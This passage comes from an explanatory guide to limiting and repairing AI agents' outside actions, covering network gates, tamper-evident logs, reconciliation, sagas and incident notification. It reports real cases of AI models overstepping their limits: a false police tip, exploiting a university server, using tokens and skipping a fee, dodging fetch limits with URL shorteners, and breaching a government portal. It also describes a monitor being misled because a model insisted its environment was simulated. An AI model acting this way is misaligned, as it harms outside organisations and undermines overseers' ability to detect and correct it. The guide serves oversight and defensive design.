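The instructions listed what the model must not do and left everything else open, like a gate that allows any tool it has no rule for. "Destructive" could be read to cover a false statement to the police, but a model may take it to mean deleting data. A longer list would still have been a directive control. A gate that refused all form submissions to outside sites would have stopped the tip without interpreting its text. Judging the text would have been harder, because an honest witness might have written much the same message. The gate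 would have had to factor in that the sender was a program, which can't have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip in one of four categories of unintended action and reports that all the cases Anthropic had identified had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tooling that blocked every case described in the paper in Anthropic's tests. Blocking known cases is a useful minimum, but it is little evidence of how the tooling will handle new ones.

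As Rijo points out, Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of records reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate how often an agent with open web access does something like this. One published figure comes from a much more dangerous setting, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

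### No outside access, or a list of permitted requests

Cutting off the internet is the simplest rule a gate can enforce. It doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on the meaning of a request, and it covers sites that nobody thought of. An organisation can instead permit listed destinations, or listed destinations and types of request. The other cases in Anthropic's report, as Bot Mutiny describes them, show how much these options differ:

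- Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to read the script's own code, and found a flaw that let it run commands on the server.
- Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map.
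- The same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.
- Claude models used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in their tool for fetching pages.

Anthropic published few details, so the last two columns of this table are partly inference.

| Case | No outside access | Listed destinations | Listed destinations and requests |
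|---|---|---|---|
| false police tip | blocked | blocked if the site isn't listed | blocked if the list allows only reading |
| commands on the university's server | blocked | probably allowed, since the task needed a tool there | blocked if the list allows only the tool's normal requests |
| requests to the map's server | blocked | probably allowed, since the map itself uses that server | blocked if the gate rejects tokens the agent wasn't issued |
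| database queries without the fee | blocked | allowed if the dashboard and database share a host | blocked in the same way |
| shortened web addresses | blocked | blocked unless the shortener is listed | blocked if the gate also checks the final address |

A list of allowed destinations is a weak control because an agent can misuse a site it has good reason to visit. Restricting the type of request helps more. Programs normally fetch web pages with GET requests and submit forms with POST requests, so a good default is to allow GET and block POST. This rule still lets some harmful actions through, because some sites make changes in response to a GET request, and a GET request can carry confidential data in its address. It also blocks harmless searches on the many sites that use POST for them, and any exception has to name the exact form and fields.

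Cutting off internet access also prevents a test from measuring how well an agent handles live websites, and Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them. For tasks like the one in Philadelphia, saved copies of web pages would probably have been enough. The model could have filled in a copy of the tip form, and the harness could have recorded the submission without sending it. Copies are less useful for tasks that depend on the site's response, such as booking a seat that another customer may take first.

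An organisation also has to verify that the cut-off works. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic explained that a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left access available, so Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration in the partner's environment. As a simple precaution, the harness can try to reach several outside addresses before each run and abort the run if any of them responds.

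The case for cutting off outside access seems strong for tests, training runs and internal jobs that don't need to affect anyone outside. They benefit only modestly from a live connection, and much of the risk falls on strangers who haven't agreed to it. But the retailer's customer-service agent needs outside access to issue refunds and answer emails.

The retailer could allow refund requests to its payment provider, messages through its mail service to customers with an open case, and submissions to the delivery company's claim form. For other websites, the agent could read pages through a tool that sends no company data, and a person would submit any forms. If the agent needs a new form twice a month, and each new entry on the list of allowed actions takes an hour to write and test, maintaining the list takes 24 hours of work a year. With these limits, an agent that comes across a police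 tip form can read the page but can't send anything.

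## Finding and repairing what was not blocked

In the earlier example, the retailer's gate stopped eight of ten wrong refunds. The company has to find the other two before it can repair them, and some repairs are possible only for a short time.

### Records the agent can't rewrite

Staff usually start looking for a wrong action in a log. The harness should write one entry before it executes a call and another when the result arrives. If the second entry is missing, for example because the server crashed just after requesting a refund, staff know that the outcome is uncertain. Each entry should record the tool, the arguments, the gate's verdict, the time and a unique number for the action.

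The agent must not be able to edit this log. The retailer can keep it on a separate machine that accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. It can also link the entries with a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each fingerprint covers the new entry *e*ᵢ and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Altering entry 50 therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the harness should copy the latest fingerprint to another system every few minutes.

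The fingerprints reveal altered log entries but not missing ones. If a script issues a refund by contacting the payment provider directly, the harness logs nothing. To find that refund, the retailer has to compare its log with the provider's list, a check accountants call reconciliation.

| Harness's log | Provider's list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| one refund of $60 | one refund of $60 | the refund went out as logged |
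| one refund of $60 | none | the request failed, and the customer is still waiting |
| one refund of $60 | two refunds of $60 | the harness retried and paid twice |
| none | one refund of $60 | a program got around the gate or used its credential |

The last case is the most urgent, because more such refunds may follow and the gate can't stop them. But two records can also match when the refund was wrong, for example if the customer never sent the kettle back. To find this error, the company needs a third record that the agent can't edit, such as the delivery company's parcel scans.

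Reconciliation is harder for web forms. Few sites let a visitor download a list of past submissions, so the retailer may have only its own log of what the harness sent.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between an action taking effect and the moment when someone who can respond knows about it. If a repair is possible only within a time *w* of the action, the company can use it only if

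detection delay + response time ≤ *w*.

If the payment provider allows cancellations until midnight and the retailer runs its reconciliation at 1 a.m., the retailer finds each wrong refund after the money has gone. If it runs the job at 11 p.m. and staff need half an hour to respond, they can cancel any wrong refund made before 11. Both schedules run the job once a day, and if refunds arrive evenly around the clock, both have an average detection delay of 12 hours. The 11 p.m. schedule is much better because the check comes before the deadline.

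The same reasoning applies to backups. If the retailer keeps them for 30 days and notices a damaged customer table 40 days after the damage occurred, every backup it still has contains the damage.

### Anthropic's search of its test records

Anthropic's 2026 review of its own tests is an unusually well documented case of late detection. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a sealed test environment and reached another company's systems. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. It notified its testing partner and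 the organisations on 27 July.

The search itself was fast, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had mostly reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. A transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Sampling works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If a company reviews a share *s* of its runs at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of *k* bad runs is

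1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

With a sample of 1 per cent and six bad runs, the chance is about 6 per cent.

The July search also missed another batch of runs with internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff noticed the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had happened in January and gone undetected for about seven months.

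Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

| | First search | Widened search |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 141,006 | about 481 million |
| Scope | cybersecurity tests | also many other tests, training environments and logs of subordinate agents |
| Method | agentic search | a scan for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged |
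| Result | three incidents | the same three and the fourth, with no others as severe |

The first stage of the wider search looked for simple signs, such as public internet addresses, and removed the 98 per cent of transcripts that had none before a model read any. It would have missed a run that reached an outside system without leaving such a sign.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is modest evidence that it works. A search that misses one incident in four would still find all four about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴).

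The first search seems to have failed because it left out relevant transcripts, not because the ones it covered were misjudged. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a list of every place where its agents run and whether each can reach outside systems, then checking the search against that list.

Even a short delay in detection can be too long to prevent harm. In one incident, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it in less than an hour, but 15 computers had already installed it. Anthropic has since added a classifier to its tests. When a model tries to leave the test environment, the classifier blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

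Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

A company can have a language model read each transcript soon after a run and raise an alert. Anthropic tested how such a monitor would have handled the three incidents it disclosed in July. It also tried Auto Mode, which reviews each action before it runs. Neither had been active during the original tests.

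| Model in the incident | Actions Auto Mode would have denied | Result of the later monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| internal research model | 7% | flagged the incident |

The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the prompts, calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50 per cent.

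A monitor sometimes needs to read the reasoning to catch harm. With the internal research model, the calls and results raised no flag, and the monitor caught the incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. It is probably safest to review each transcript once with the reasoning and once without, and to have a person look at any flag from either review. This would cost more and raise more false alarms.

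Investigators can be misled in the same way, because a transcript is good evidence of what an agent did but weaker evidence of why. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased, and that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said.

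### Restoring, revoking and recalling

Before repairing a wrong action, the retailer should revoke the agent's access, as in an emergency stop, so that the agent can't repeat the damage meanwhile. Revoking access doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

Restoring a backup undoes changes to the company's own data, but it undoes good changes too. Suppose the agent damages the customer table at 10 a.m. and staff notice at 4 p.m. If they restore the whole database from 9 a.m., they lose seven hours of orders. With a log of the agent's edits, they can restore only the records it changed, although they still have to check whether anyone has corrected those records since. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete the backups, or one mistake could destroy both the data and its backups.

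To recall a payment, the retailer asks its bank to contact the payee's bank, which may need the payee's consent to return the money. The chance of success falls quickly the longer the payment goes undetected, because the payee may withdraw the money. If a refund has reached a customer's card, the retailer may have to ask the customer to pay it back.

### Sagas

Many jobs consist of several steps on different systems, and no single backup covers them all. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to organise such jobs in *Sagas* (1987). They were concerned with database transactions that run for hours. A database normally locks the records that a transaction uses, so a long one holds up everyone else. A saga splits it into shorter transactions *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which commits separately. Every step except the last has a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ that offsets it. The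 system guarantees that either all the steps run,

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ,

or some of them run and the system then compensates for them in reverse order,

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁.

The disadvantage is that other programs can see and use the intermediate results, so compensation undoes what the step was meant to do but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. For example, an airline can cancel a reservation while other passengers go on booking seats.

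Suppose a customer asks the retailer what a coffee grinder costs, and the agent mistakenly places an order for one at $120. The fees in this table are invented.

| Step | Compensating step | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| record the order and reserve a grinder | cancel the order and release the grinder | another buyer may have found it out of stock |
| charge the customer's card $120 | refund $120 | a $3 card fee, and several days without the money for the customer |
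| hand the parcel to the delivery company | have the parcel returned | $16 in delivery charges |
| email a confirmation | email a correction | the customer has read both emails |

The company loses $19 and some staff time even if every compensating step succeeds. It saves the $16 if it discovers the mistake before the delivery company collects the parcel, but if it finds out after delivery, it needs the customer's help to get the grinder back.

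In the original scheme, the last step has no compensation because a saga that completes it has succeeded. But an agent can complete every step of an order that nobody wanted, so the retailer also needs a compensating step for the last step, the email. The compensating steps run in reverse order, so the correction email goes out first. It should tell the customer that a refund will follow, because the company has not paid it yet. The grinder returns to stock last, because if the company released it first, the shop might sell a grinder that was still in a delivery van.

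Retrying is sometimes a better response to a failure than compensation. If the customer did want the grinder and the delivery company's system is down, the retailer should keep the order and retry the shipment later. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery. Putting the steps that are hardest to offset at the end also helps, because most failures then occur before them.

Compensating steps can fail too, or run twice after a crash, so each needs an identifier, like the requests that *Cordon* releases. They also have to pass the gate, so if the agent wrongly charges a customer $600, the $500 daily limit will block the refund. The rule needs an exception for a refund that goes to the same card as a logged charge and doesn't exceed that charge.

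### Repair inside the agent's loop

The author of a saga has to write each compensating step in advance. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes software that gives the agent more general repair instructions and has it carry them out immediately. Each rule names a tool, an incident to look for after that tool runs, and a repair, all in ordinary language. Under one rule, if a sensitive file is in an unprotected folder, the agent deletes that copy and then checks that no other sensitive files are exposed.

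After a tool call, the agent itself judges whether the incident has occurred. If so, it carries out the repair and ends its original task. It then writes a rule to block similar plans in later runs.

Xiao and colleagues tested the software with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent. This table adds up their results by category.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Effective blocking rule written |
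|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-running agent | 567 | 542 | 122 | 535 |
| simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| web-browsing agent | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The code-running agent repaired all 122 incidents in the categories where Xiao and colleagues considered repair possible, but those were only 7 of 25 categories and about a fifth of the incidents. The other categories include reading, deleting and publishing sensitive files, as well as several kinds of faulty code. The agent could perhaps have rewritten the faulty code, so the repairable share may be somewhat larger. Even so, finding an incident within seconds doesn't help much if the action took full effect at once.

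Checks took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and repairs took 11 to 26 seconds. On harmless tasks, the checks made runs about 40 per cent longer. The software raised no false alarms on 50 harmless robot tasks or 35 harmless browser tasks, although the browsing agent completed only 8 of those 35. Zero false alarms in 50 tasks is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6 per cent.

The developers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk, so the agent had a description of the kind of incident to look for. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection ranged from 85 to 96 per cent. Some repairs were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file that had no backup.

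The main weakness is that the agent has to recognise its own mistake. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that reliability may fall on complex tasks, and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or another check. An agent that had convinced itself its surroundings were simulated, as Mythos 5 had, might well find nothing to repair. The retailer could let its agent tidy up misplaced files this way, but it should reconcile refunds independently of the agent.

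### Notification

When an agent's action affects someone else's system, often only the system's owner can repair it, and the owner may not know that anything has happened. The company whose agent acted then has to tell them. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website shows how long this can take.

The agent was researching medical spending when it gained access to non-public data through a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of these dates from emails and messages presented to parliament.

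| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | the agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | the agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | the agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
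| about 19 September | the prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | the prime minister announces it | 97 |

The first 54 days were mostly detection delay. The agency had not noticed the breach, and OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI knew about the breach during the next 29 days, but its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before disclosing it. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform those affected "even with partial information", Information Age reports. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

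OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Prime minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

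The direct harm appears to have been small. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said that the agent had accessed no personal information. But the vulnerability remained after the agent had finished, and anyone else could have found it. The 29 days prolonged that risk, because only the government could close the portal and move the data to more secure systems, as it eventually did.

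Anthropic notified its testing partner and the affected organisations three days after finding its first three incidents, with a weekend in between, so faster notice is feasible. A first message needs only the time of the action, the system it affected, what the sender knows so far and a person to contact. The retailer should keep a list of security contacts at its payment provider, bank and delivery company, and phone them if nobody acknowledges the message.

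Australia is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties start only when a company knows about an incident, and that finding incidents is expensive. A reporting duty alone could therefore favour companies that don't look for them. A law could avoid this by also requiring companies to keep their agents' logs and search them at set intervals.
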